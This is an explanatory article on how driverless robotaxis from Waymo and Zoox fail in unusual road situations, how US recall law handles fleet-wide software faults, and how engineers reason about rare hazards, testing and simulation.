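# How self-driving cars fail in unusual situations, and when one car's error should change the whole fleet

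## Driverless cars, their fleets and what a recall is

A driverless car travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving. Most driverless cars in the United States work as taxis, called robotaxis, which passengers order through a phone app. The company that develops the ADS usually owns the cars too. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs by far the largest American fleet. Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs a much smaller one.

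Robotaxis cope well with ordinary traffic. They have failed, sometimes badly, when they met something out of the ordinary, such as smoke, floodwater, a lane closed for roadworks or a police officer directing traffic by hand. When a human driver blunders into a flooded road, nobody concludes much about the next driver. When a robotaxi does it, the company has to wonder about all its other cars, because nearly all of them run the same software. So companies and regulators have answered single errors with a fleet-wide response, meaning a measure that covers every car sharing the suspected fault. After one empty Zoox car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026, for instance, Zoox recalled the software on 105 cars, as it explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator.)

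Whether that is a sensible way to treat one car's mistake depends partly on how the cars drive and partly on the legal definition of a recall, which differs a good deal from what most people imagine.

### How an ADS makes a decision

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead. The ADS has a second or two to decide whether the car should wait behind the van or go round it.

A driverless car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras capture colour and shape. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the results. The software then matches the sensor data against a detailed stored map to find the car's position in its lane.

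The next step is recognition. Neural networks, which are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, sort the points and pixels into objects and give each one a type, a position, a speed and a measure of confidence. They classify the van as a stationary vehicle, but it could be waiting in a queue or parked for ten minutes. Small clues, such as hazard lights or an open rear door, can help show which.

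The software then predicts what everything nearby might do. For each object, it usually produces several possible futures, each with a probability. For example, the van might stay put, or it might pull out just as the car draws level.

Last comes the choice of a path. The software generates candidate paths and scores each one against the possible futures, with penalties for collisions, broken traffic rules, harsh braking and delay. In its simplest form the score is

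expected cost of a path = Σ (probability of a future) × (cost of the path in that future)

and the lowest score wins. Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Let going round the van cost 1 if the van stays put and 1,000 if it pulls out, and let waiting cost 10 either way. If the software puts the chance of the van pulling out at 5%, going round costs 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51, and the car waits. If it puts the chance at 0.5%, going round costs about 6, and the car goes. The road and the sensor data are identical in the two cases. Only the prediction has changed.

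The whole cycle repeats many times a second, and its output goes to the steering, brakes and motor. Real planners use far more terms than this, and some newer designs merge several of the stages into one large network, so the stages are less distinct than this description suggests. Separating the stages still helps to locate a fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. The first is a fault in recognition and the second a fault in choosing a path, and they need different repairs.

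Sometimes the software finds no acceptable path, or a sensor stops working. The car then needs a fallback, which is whatever it does when it can't continue normally, such as stopping in its lane or pulling over. Engineers aim for the least risky way to stop, which depends heavily on where the car is. The software usually triggers the fallback when its own checks detect a problem. If it misreads a dangerous scene as a normal one, the car keeps driving.

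Driver-assistance systems can steer and brake on the highway, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road and taking over when needed. Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) is responsible for the "entire dynamic driving task", so no one in the car is responsible for catching its mistakes.

### Operating scope, remote assistance and software releases

Each company allows its ADS to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds and times, and in certain weather. These conditions are the ADS's operating scope, which engineers call the operational design domain. Map boundaries and weather limits define much of it. For example, a robotaxi won't take passengers to a street outside its map, and the company may hold cars back when heavy rain is due.

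In California, the state must also approve a wider operating scope. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved one for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo then needed the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, to approve a revised passenger safety plan, and requested that approval in its *Advice Letter 0004*. Narrowing the scope is quicker because a company can do it without first adding new capabilities to its cars. After trouble with flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had this interim change by April 20, 2026, while a lasting remedy was still in development.

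Limiting a car's operating scope works best for conditions that are known in advance. A company can exclude freeways or storms in the forecast, but it cannot draw a map boundary around a fire that started five minutes ago.

Remote assistance covers some of that gap. When the software can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to a member of staff, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. The ADS normally keeps control of the steering and brakes while it carries out the advice, partly because a mobile connection can lag or drop out. Such faults matter much less for advice such as "go round on the left" than for steering in real time. In the Zoox smoke incident, the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped inside the fire scene, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker, whom Zoox calls a "teleguidance tactician". Remote assistance that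 begins with a request from the car can't do much about a hazard that the software has not registered.

The cars in a fleet share software releases. Engineers change the software, test it in simulation and on the road, and then send the new version to the cars wirelessly, which the industry calls an over-the-air update. Nobody has to take a car to a workshop. An update can apply a lesson from one car in Phoenix to every car in Atlanta, but it can also spread a mistake to all of them. Zoox's recall covers software that it had been installing since April 23, 2026. The recall form, plainly designed for physical parts, lists April 23 to July 15 as the "production dates" of the defective equipment.

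An update can reach a whole fleet in a day or take several weeks. Zoox released its smoke update on July 15 to all the affected cars it had on public roads. Waymo's fix for cars that misread police hand signals took from mid-September to early November 2026 to reach the fleet, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A company may stagger a release on purpose so that a new fault shows up in a few cars before it reaches thousands, but part of the fleet then runs the old software for several more weeks.

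The cars in a fleet are also not identical. Waymo runs a fifth and a sixth generation of its ADS, and in July 2026 it began testing the sixth on a new type of car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. Each of the two recalls that Waymo filed that November covered both generations, so different hardware did not limit either fault to one generation.

### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo says little about how many cars it has, and its recall filings are the most reliable source for the number. The two November recalls each cover 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that this appears to be the entire driverless fleet. Earlier filings give an idea of how the fleet has grown. A recall that NHTSA acknowledged in June 2026 covered 3,871 units of the fifth-generation system, and one from May 2025 covered 1,212 cars that had run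 software from before November 2024.

Press reports fit these numbers fairly well. In September, Bloomberg estimated that the fleet had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, more than 300 in Austin, more than 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, and roughly 100 or fewer in each of the other cities (reproduced in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). By the end of October, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

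Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) takes those figures from a Semafor report based on unnamed sources. Going by the November recalls, Waymo would have to add some 3,500 cars in about six weeks to meet the first target, so both targets are probably best read as ambitions. Even partial success would multiply the number of cars a single software fault can affect.

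The best recent figure for trips covers only California. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In February the company had claimed just over 400,000 a week across all six metropolitan areas it then served. Ride counts also understate how much the cars drive, because nearly half of Waymo's California miles are without a passenger.

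Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total excludes its newer cities. Earlier that year, Waymo said its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that occurs once every million miles comes up about four times a week across the fleet.

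Zoox has 105 cars, about one-fortieth as many as Waymo. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Baidu and Pony.ai run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where American recall law does not apply.

### What a recall is in US law

In law, a recall means that a manufacturer notifies NHTSA, and normally the owners, that a product has a safety defect, and then remedies the defect free of charge. The cars need not go back to a garage.

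Under the governing statute, which dates from 1966, a defect is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, even if nobody has been hurt. The defect can be in performance, material or construction, and the duty to recall covers equipment as well as whole vehicles. NHTSA treats an ADS and its software as equipment, which is why recall numbers like 26E044 contain an E.

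A federal appeals court held in 1975, in a case about General Motors truck wheels, that a defect normally involves a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number. Zoox filed a recall over one event, the only one of its kind that it had found. This is less odd for software, because every copy of a release contains the same code. On the recall form, a company reports what percentage of the listed products have the defect. For a bad batch of bolts, that might be 2%. Zoox entered 100%, as did Waymo in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), where the recalled item is every copy of the fifth-generation software older than a given release.

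Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, but that decision can come long after the first incident. Waymo's cars drove into freeway work zones around Phoenix once on April 11, 2026, and five more times on April 19, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on May 18. Waymo decided on a recall on June 8, The Washington Times (2026) reported. NHTSA dates the company's report June 12, four working days after the decision and two months after the first incident. NHTSA has long held that a company can't delay reporting indefinitely by declining to decide, but the rule leaves considerable room to investigate and to argue about when the evidence was strong enough.

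The date on the public copy of a recall report may be later than the original filing date, because companies amend these reports and the amended version carries a new date. This is why the public copy of Waymo's June report is dated July 2. Zoox's safety committee made its determination on July 7, and the report on NHTSA's website is dated July 16, seven working days later. That gap does not by itself show that Zoox was late.

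The recall document is called a Part 573 report, after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The manufacturer must identify the product, give the number of units, and describe the defect and its danger. It must also give a chronology of how it reached its decision, the remedy, and the schedule for notifying owners and dealers. Some of this is unusually easy for a robotaxi company. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, Waymo identified the affected cars by checking the software on each one, which it could do because it owned them all.

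Once a manufacturer has concluded that a safety defect exists, it is legally required to report it, even if it has no remedy yet. Waymo had only its interim limits in place when it reported the flooding defect. NHTSA accepted the recall and told the company to describe the eventual remedy in an amended report. Companies like to call such filings voluntary, as Waymo did with its two November filings, which is fair in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered the recalls.

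In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to thousands of owners, who have to book a visit to a dealer, and some never do. A robotaxi company is the manufacturer, owner and mechanic. Zoox told NHTSA that it had "no owners or dealers to notify" because it had never sold the equipment. The company has often finished the repair before the public hears of the recall. Waymo finished its hand-signal update on November 6, 2026, and filed the recall on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on cars that drove on too soon at stopped school buses, Waymo described the fault as something the cars did before they received the remedy. The May 2025 recall covered even older software, as the release that marks its cut-off had come out six months before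 the report.

For cars like these, the recall is mostly a public record of a repair that anyone can use later to check whether the repair held. Other recalls change where the cars drive. Waymo's second November filing, on closed freeway lanes, had no software remedy, and Waymo had already stopped its freeway trips nationwide after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The recall covered all 4,488 cars, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that they would keep operating normally on city streets.

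## What makes a road situation unusual, and how often a fleet meets one

When a robotaxi does something strange, people usually call the situation an edge case, meaning one so rare or odd that engineers may not have designed or tested the system for it. The long tail is all of these rare situations taken together. A few kinds of event make up most driving, and a very large number of rare kinds make up the rest. People use "edge case" for at least four different things, which need different repairs.

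### Four meanings of "edge case"

Some situations are rare in the world. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he mentions a stop sign he has seen at naval air stations, where drivers must give way to crossing jet fighters.

Other situations are ordinary but missing from the training data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where such clothing is common. Engineers call these situations out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ statistically from the examples the software learned from.

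Sometimes every object in the scene is familiar and only the combination is new. Any good training set contains plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour can depend on whether a sign's pole is fixed in the ground. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stop and stay there until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

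It also matters whether the scene is missing from the training data, the test data or both. Neural networks generalise to some extent, so software may cope with a scene it never trained on, and a test that includes the scene would show whether it does. If the tests lack the scene too, the company finds out only when a car meets it on the road.

The company decides which situations fall outside a car's operating scope, and that has little to do with how rare they are. Rain is common in Seattle, but it is outside the scope of a car that may drive only on dry roads. Most robotaxis' scope includes a rare event like a building on fire, if it happens on a mapped street in fine weather.

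Finally, self-driving cars also handle some common situations badly. Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi mishaps don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common, and gave Waymo's trouble with school buses as an example. Koopman would count them, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He also argues that any mistake by a driverless car, unless some equipment was defective, means by definition that the car met an edge case.

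That last step seems too broad. It usefully directs engineers to their data, but if every error is an edge case, calling an error an edge case explains nothing about it. It also assumes that the training was at fault, when a car might recognise a hazard correctly and still drive badly because engineers set the wrong penalties in its path-scoring. Koopman acknowledges that some people object to the claim.

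His complaint about how companies use the term is easier to accept. He thinks they often call something an edge case to deflect an embarrassing news story, as if rare meant harmless. Waymo used similar language in November 2026 when it attributed its recall over closed freeway lanes to "unusual circumstances", The Straits Times reported, while California's regulator described a series of incidents in which the cars entered active construction zones.

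### When nothing is broken: ISO 21448

Much of car safety engineering concerns malfunctions, such as a sensor that dies or a program that crashes. The standard ISO 26262 covers these. But a robotaxi can drive into floodwater with every part working as its engineers intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for cases like this. Companies follow it voluntarily.

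Its central term is functional insufficiency, which means that the design falls short even though nothing is broken. The shortfall may be in the specification, which is what engineers required the system to do, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system can't process it properly.

An insufficiency causes trouble only when some feature of the situation activates it. ISO calls this feature a triggering condition. Suppose a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate recognition. The inaccuracy was there before the car reached the sign, so a fleet can drive millions of miles with a serious weakness and have no incidents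 until a triggering condition occurs.

The standard also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them. Ansys, a maker of engineering software, explains in its guide to the standard that most of the effort goes into scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe, and that the priority is to discover them. Once engineers know about a hazardous scenario, they can change the software or restrict where the car drives.

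Some hazards will be discovered only after the cars are in service, and the 2022 edition of the ISO standard added a clause on monitoring during that period. ISO asks that the remaining risk not be unreasonable, but does not expect a company to find every hazard. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that society considers unacceptable in the context. In practice, a company has to choose a target, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, and justify it.

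Koopman and Widen (2024) argued in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry's safety standards concentrate on hazards already identified and assume that a human is supervising the car. Removing the human makes the problem much larger, because the car then has to handle whatever it meets on its own. This criticism applies less to ISO 21448 than to most standards, since it has a clause on evaluating unknown scenarios. But nobody can write a test for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the evaluation has to rely heavily on statistics.

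### A fire scene, a flooded road and a stopped school bus

The four meanings come apart when applied to three situations that robotaxis have handled badly.

| | Fire scene under smoke | Flooded road | Stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in the world? | Per mile, yes | In most weeks, yes | No |
| Scarce in the training data? | Probably | Probably | The bus, surely not; some combinations of signals, perhaps |
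| Outside the operating scope? | Usually not | Only if the company excludes it | No |

The fire scene looks most like a true edge case, but even there the label is doubtful. Fires are rare on any one street, but a company with thousands of cars in 15 cities has to expect them, and NHTSA denies that emergency scenes are edge cases. The smoke is probably scarce in the data. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes experiments in which Koopman's group deliberately degraded camera images and found that haze was a significant problem for neural networks. Software that recognises a fire engine in clear air may miss the same engine behind smoke. In ISO's terms, the smoke is then the triggering condition and the weak recognition is a performance insufficiency. If the engineers never specified what a car should do at a fire that nobody has cordoned off, there is also an insufficiency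 of specification.

Floods are unlikely in any given week but close to certain over several years. Koopman uses them as an example of a scene far from all the training data. Software trained on dry and wet roads might handle a damp road poorly, but a damp road is between the two. A flooded road is beyond both, so the software may have nothing to extrapolate from. Floods also show how arbitrary the operating scope can be. When Waymo tightened its weather limits in spring 2026, some flood-prone driving moved out of scope, although the roads and the cars' ability to judge water had not changed. Such a limit works only if the company or the car notices in time that conditions have crossed it.

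School buses run every school day, so rarity doesn't excuse mistakes around them. A car must stop when the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. But the signals vary. The stop arm may be extended or folded back, and a crossing guard may be holding a stop paddle up or letting it hang upside down. Only the raised paddle means stop. The data might contain thousands of buses and still lack some of these combinations.

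A self-driving car's failure at a school bus may come from a person's mistake rather than from software that failed to recognize something unfamiliar. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, described a robotaxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, as three human drivers also did. A remote assistant had been asked whether this was a school bus with active signals. Koopman attributes the incident to the assistant, so training the software on more pictures of buses might not have prevented it.

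### How often a fleet meets a rare event

Whether an event counts as rare also depends on how much somebody drives. A person who drives 13,500 miles a year will meet an event that happens once per million miles about once in 74 years. Over 60 years (810,000 miles), the chance of never meeting it is e^(−0.81), or about 44%.

Waymo's fleet, at its 4 million miles a week, meets it about four times a week. Rarer events come up too:

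| Average distance between events | Driver covering 13,500 miles a year | Fleet covering 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | once in 74 years | four times a week |
| 100 million miles | once in 7,400 years | twice a year |
| 1 billion miles | once in 74,000 years | once in nearly five years |

The fleet meets these events no more often per mile than anyone else, but it drives as much as about 15,000 people. Together, those people would also meet the once-per-million-mile event four times a week, but hardly any of them would meet it twice, so hardly any would learn from it. A company that owns the whole fleet can learn from all of the roughly 200 examples it gets each year.

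A larger fleet meets more unusual situations, which gives it more examples and more chances to fail. Waymo's cars average roughly 1,000 miles each per week, based on the mileage and the fleet size in its June recall. If the company reached 20,000 cars and each drove as much, an event that happens once every million miles would come up about 20 times a week.

These averages are based on the assumption that events arrive independently, but some of the most important ones don't. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, lists power cuts, floods, snowstorms, tornadoes and earthquakes as events that are inevitable but outside the cars' experience. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled. An event like this may not happen for months and then affect hundreds of cars at once, which is far harder to staff for than four events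 a week, spread evenly.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Unusual road situations are hard to prepare for because there are so many kinds. If there were only one, a fleet would find it quickly and engineers could fix the car's response. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring at random, on average once per 10 million miles. A company that drives 10 million test miles and perfectly fixes the car's response to every kind it meets would still have about 370 kinds left.

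If occurrences are independent, the chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is

P(unseen after T miles) ≈ e^(−T/M)

where M is the average distance between occurrences of that kind. Here T and M are both 10 million, so the chance is e^(−1), or about 0.368, and about 368 of the 1,000 kinds remain unseen. Each of them still occurs once per 10 million miles, so some unseen hazard comes up about every 10,000,000 / 368 miles, or once per 27,000 miles. Before the testing, the figure was once per 10,000. All those miles and 632 perfect repairs have made the car less than three times better. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet one of the leftover hazards about 150 times a week.

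In this example, more testing eventually solves the problem. After 50 million miles, only about seven kinds are left, and together they come up once per 1.5 million miles. Koopman argues that testing may help much less in the real world. In his 2018 talk, he compared two worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve in each. The table compares his two cases with the example above.

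| Kinds of hazard | Each kind occurs once per | Test miles | Kinds still unseen | Miles between hazards, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 10 million | 368 | 10,000 → 27,000 |
| 100 | 100 million miles | 1 billion | almost certainly none | 1 million → practically no hazards |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 1 billion | about 99,000 | 1 million → 1.01 million |

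With 100 kinds of rare event, the testers meet each one about ten times and can fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, they meet only about 1% of them, and fixing those makes almost no difference. A distribution has a heavy tail when very many very rare events add up to a substantial risk, as in the second case. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through test driving and fixing failures alone.

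Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). In the world with 100,000 kinds, cars driving that far would have met about 300 of them.

Russell Ong, of the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that many executives would be content with 99.9% reliability, but that traditional carmakers have learned they need closer to 99.997%. iMerit sells help with edge cases, so Ong has an interest in a high standard. Going from 99.9% to 99.997% means cutting failures by a factor of about 33. If every problem found were fixed perfectly, this would take about 35 million miles of driving with 1,000 kinds of hazard, and about 350 billion miles with 100,000 kinds. At Waymo's current pace, driving 350 billion miles would take nearly 1,700 years.

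A lot depends on how heavy the tail is, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A company could estimate this from its logs. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has been seen exactly once. In both of Koopman's scenarios, a fleet would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Almost none of them would be the only one of their kind if there were 100 kinds, but nearly all would be if there were 100,000.

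The arithmetic depends on which hazards count as the same kind. Waymo's cars drove into Phoenix work zones six times in April 2026. If one repair would have prevented all six, they were one kind of hazard, but if each needed its own repair, they were six. The arithmetic also treats every kind as a separate problem, though training on one sort of roadworks may well help with another. That would make the tail lighter than a simple count suggests. Imperfect repairs and the continual appearance of new hazards have the opposite effect.

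Real crash data provide a check on the invented numbers. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault. If hazards came up once per 27,000 miles and each one injured somebody, there would be about 37 such crashes per million miles, more than 50 times as many. Either the invented rate is much too high for today's fleet, or nearly all of these encounters end without injury, and probably both are true to some extent. A fleet can therefore face a heavy tail of surprises and still have a good overall injury record.

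Koopman would reply that a near miss is still a safety problem and that "Getting lucky doesn't scale". He compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which exist even though a sample of a million tickets will very likely contain none. He asks only that companies find enough edge cases for the public to accept the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

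If engineers can't list every hazard in advance, the car needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations so that it can slow down, stop or request help. The simplest method uses a neural network's confidence score for its own output. Another method, which takes more computation, runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Others measure how far a new scene lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

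Networks often classify things they have never seen with high confidence. A network trained only on dry and wet roads may confidently classify floodwater as a wet road, because those are its only two categories. Koopman considers the problem far from solved.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that real hazards occur once per 27,000 miles, and that a detector catches all of them but also raises a false alarm once per 1,000 miles. Remote staff would then receive about 27 false alarms for every real one. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, that means 4,000 false alarms and about 150 real ones each week, and staff who see that many harmless scenes could easily start approving them out of habit. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more hazards.

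Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may also need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 440 feet in ten seconds, so it generally has to stop before anyone can advise it. Despite these problems, he believes that robotaxis still need remote assistants, except within very narrow limits, because training will not cover the tail of rare situations.

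### Simulating rare ones

Simulation lets engineers stage a rare event as often as they like without endangering anybody, but measuring how likely a crash is still takes a lot of computing. If a crash happens in one simulated trip in a million, engineers who replay ordinary traffic need about 100 million trips to estimate that probability to within about 10% of its true value.

Importance sampling reduces the number. The simulator deliberately makes dangerous behaviour more common and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is

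estimated crash probability = (1/n) × Σ (1 if trip i crashes, otherwise 0) × p(i)/q(i)

where n is the number of trips, p(i) is the probability of trip i in real traffic and q(i) is its probability in the simulator. If drivers cut in sharply once in 10,000 merges on the road and once in 10 in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied an adaptive version of this method in 2018 to a complete driving system in a highway scenario. It was 2 to 20 times faster than replaying ordinary traffic. At the upper end, the 100 million trips would shrink to 5 million.

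That saving is useful, but it applies only to events that the traffic model already includes. If nobody has put a collapsed power line into the model, its probability there is zero, and sampling will never produce one. Koopman likewise said in his 2018 talk that simulation and closed test tracks test only what somebody has thought of.

More recent work tries to get around this by starting from failures on the road and using generative AI to generate more examples like them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools, Meteor and Genario, that the company uses to look for rare failures systematically and turn them into targeted training. Mobileye supplies driving technology and is describing its own product, so this is better evidence of what engineers are attempting than of how well it works. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unfamiliar combinations of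 ordinary things, but bets that it won't be enough, because the generator is also a statistical model with limits.

Even training on a realistic set of generated floods might not stop a car from driving into water. Koopman suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end networks, which learn the whole task from sensor data to driving, because engineers can't easily tell which training examples would change it. He presents this as speculation, prompted partly by a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses.

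## Missing a hazard, and seeing it but acting wrongly

To fix a driving error, engineers first have to find the step that caused it. A car may hit a pole because its software never detected the pole, or because the software detected it and planned a path through it anyway. The damage looks the same in both cases, but a better camera won't prevent the crash if the software already detects the pole.

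An ADS can go wrong in recognising what is around the car, predicting what will happen next, choosing a path, or carrying information over from one moment to the next. Each cycle of the software starts from the ADS's memory, a record left by earlier cycles of nearby objects, their recent movement, and anything the car is waiting for. If the software deletes an item too early, or keeps one that is no longer true, every later step works from bad information.

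Errors also carry over into later steps. Software that mistakes a pedestrian for a post will predict no movement and plan a path close to the person. The prediction and the path are wrong only because the recognition was, so it makes sense to sort failures by the earliest step that went wrong.

For robotaxis, the public evidence for this kind of sorting is limited and comes mainly from Part 573 reports. The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Of the seven reports that supply most of the cases here, the field is blank in two and has "NR", for "not reported", in four. In the seventh, Zoox repeated its description of the defect. The descriptions are more useful, though each company wrote about its own product, often after weeks of discussion with NHTSA.

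### Recognition: smoke, a pole, gates and chains

The Zoox smoke incident happened in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The street had no cones until after the car had reversed out, when the emergency crew placed them across two of the three through-lanes.

Zoox told NHTSA that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That could mean the software detected the smoke too late or never detected it. The car braked hard only after it had entered the scene, and it might have been reacting to the smoke, a fire engine inside it, or a person. Zoox gave neither the car's speed nor its distance from the scene when it began to brake, so an outsider can't tell which fault occurred.

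Zoox said its update "enhances existing capability", so the software could already detect smoke to some extent. The company also had measures to keep its cars away from active fires, but they didn't keep this car away. Zoox investigated the root cause for more than two weeks, but left the cause field blank in both the NHTSA report of July 8 and the amended version of July 16.

Smoke is difficult for an ADS because lidar pulses bounce off airborne particles, so a cloud of smoke can produce a cloud of points where there is nothing solid. Steam from a manhole and exhaust on a cold morning do the same. A car that braked hard for every puff of steam would risk being rear-ended, so engineers try to filter such points out. A filter that removes harmless steam may also remove the smoke from a burning building. Zoox has not said whether this happened, but any company that makes its cars more sensitive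 to smoke also has to keep them from overreacting to steam.

Smoke also matters mostly as a sign of other hazards. A car can drive through thin smoke without damage, but there may be hoses, firefighters and vehicles behind it. The software therefore has to infer an emergency that it can't yet detect directly. The problem extends beyond Zoox, at least according to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who had complained of driverless cars that failed to recognise smoke, flares and flashing lights.

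In the case of Waymo's utility pole, the software had almost certainly detected the object. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. The car suffered some damage and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
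- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo didn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. An ADS needs such an estimate so that the car doesn't swerve into the next lane to avoid a plastic bag. But if a solid object gets a score as low as a bag's, the car may drive into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives stopping well clear of the pole a penalty of 5, because the car would block part of the alley, and that stopping at the edge means hitting the pole. Even if the sensors measure the pole's position to within an inch, the software will choose the path that hits it if the penalty for the collision is 2, but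 will keep the car clear if the penalty is 1,000.

This was a recognition failure in the broad sense that the software detected an object but misjudged what it was. Waymo did not explain why a wooden utility pole, a common object, scored so low. That explanation is the most important thing missing from the report, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether tree trunks or bollards had low scores too.

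The missing road edge seems to have been a simpler mistake. Waymo said its update would make the map meet the company's specifications near poles, which implies that in places the map had not met them. In ISO 21448's terms, that looks more like an ordinary failure to build what the engineers had specified than a functional insufficiency.

Given a low damage score, the other conditions for the crash could occur together fairly often, because they are not independent. Alleys often have no kerb, their poles may stand in the paved surface with nothing else around them, and a car that pulls over in an alley has to drive close to the edge. If all four conditions were independent and each held at one pole in ten, they would coincide at only one pole in 10,000.

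It is harder to tell which kind of failure caused the collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on December 11, 2024, for a total of 16 in about two years. None caused injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that they happened because of "the manner in which the object was detected" or because of how the ADS responded to the detection. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reported that the software sometimes failed to detect thin objects. That is a reasonable guess about some of the collisions, but it is more specific than Waymo's explanation.

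The spacing of lidar pulses makes it plausible that a car would fail to detect a chain. If a lidar's rows of laser pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring rows are about 3 inches apart at 150 feet, so a taut chain half an inch thick will usually hang between two of them. At 30 feet, the rows are about 0.6 inches apart and will usually hit the chain. But a car at 25 mph needs about 30 feet to brake to a stop on dry road, even if the software reacts instantly. Real chains sag, which makes them cross several rows, and cameras may detect them sooner. Still, the software gets little data about a chain until the car is close.

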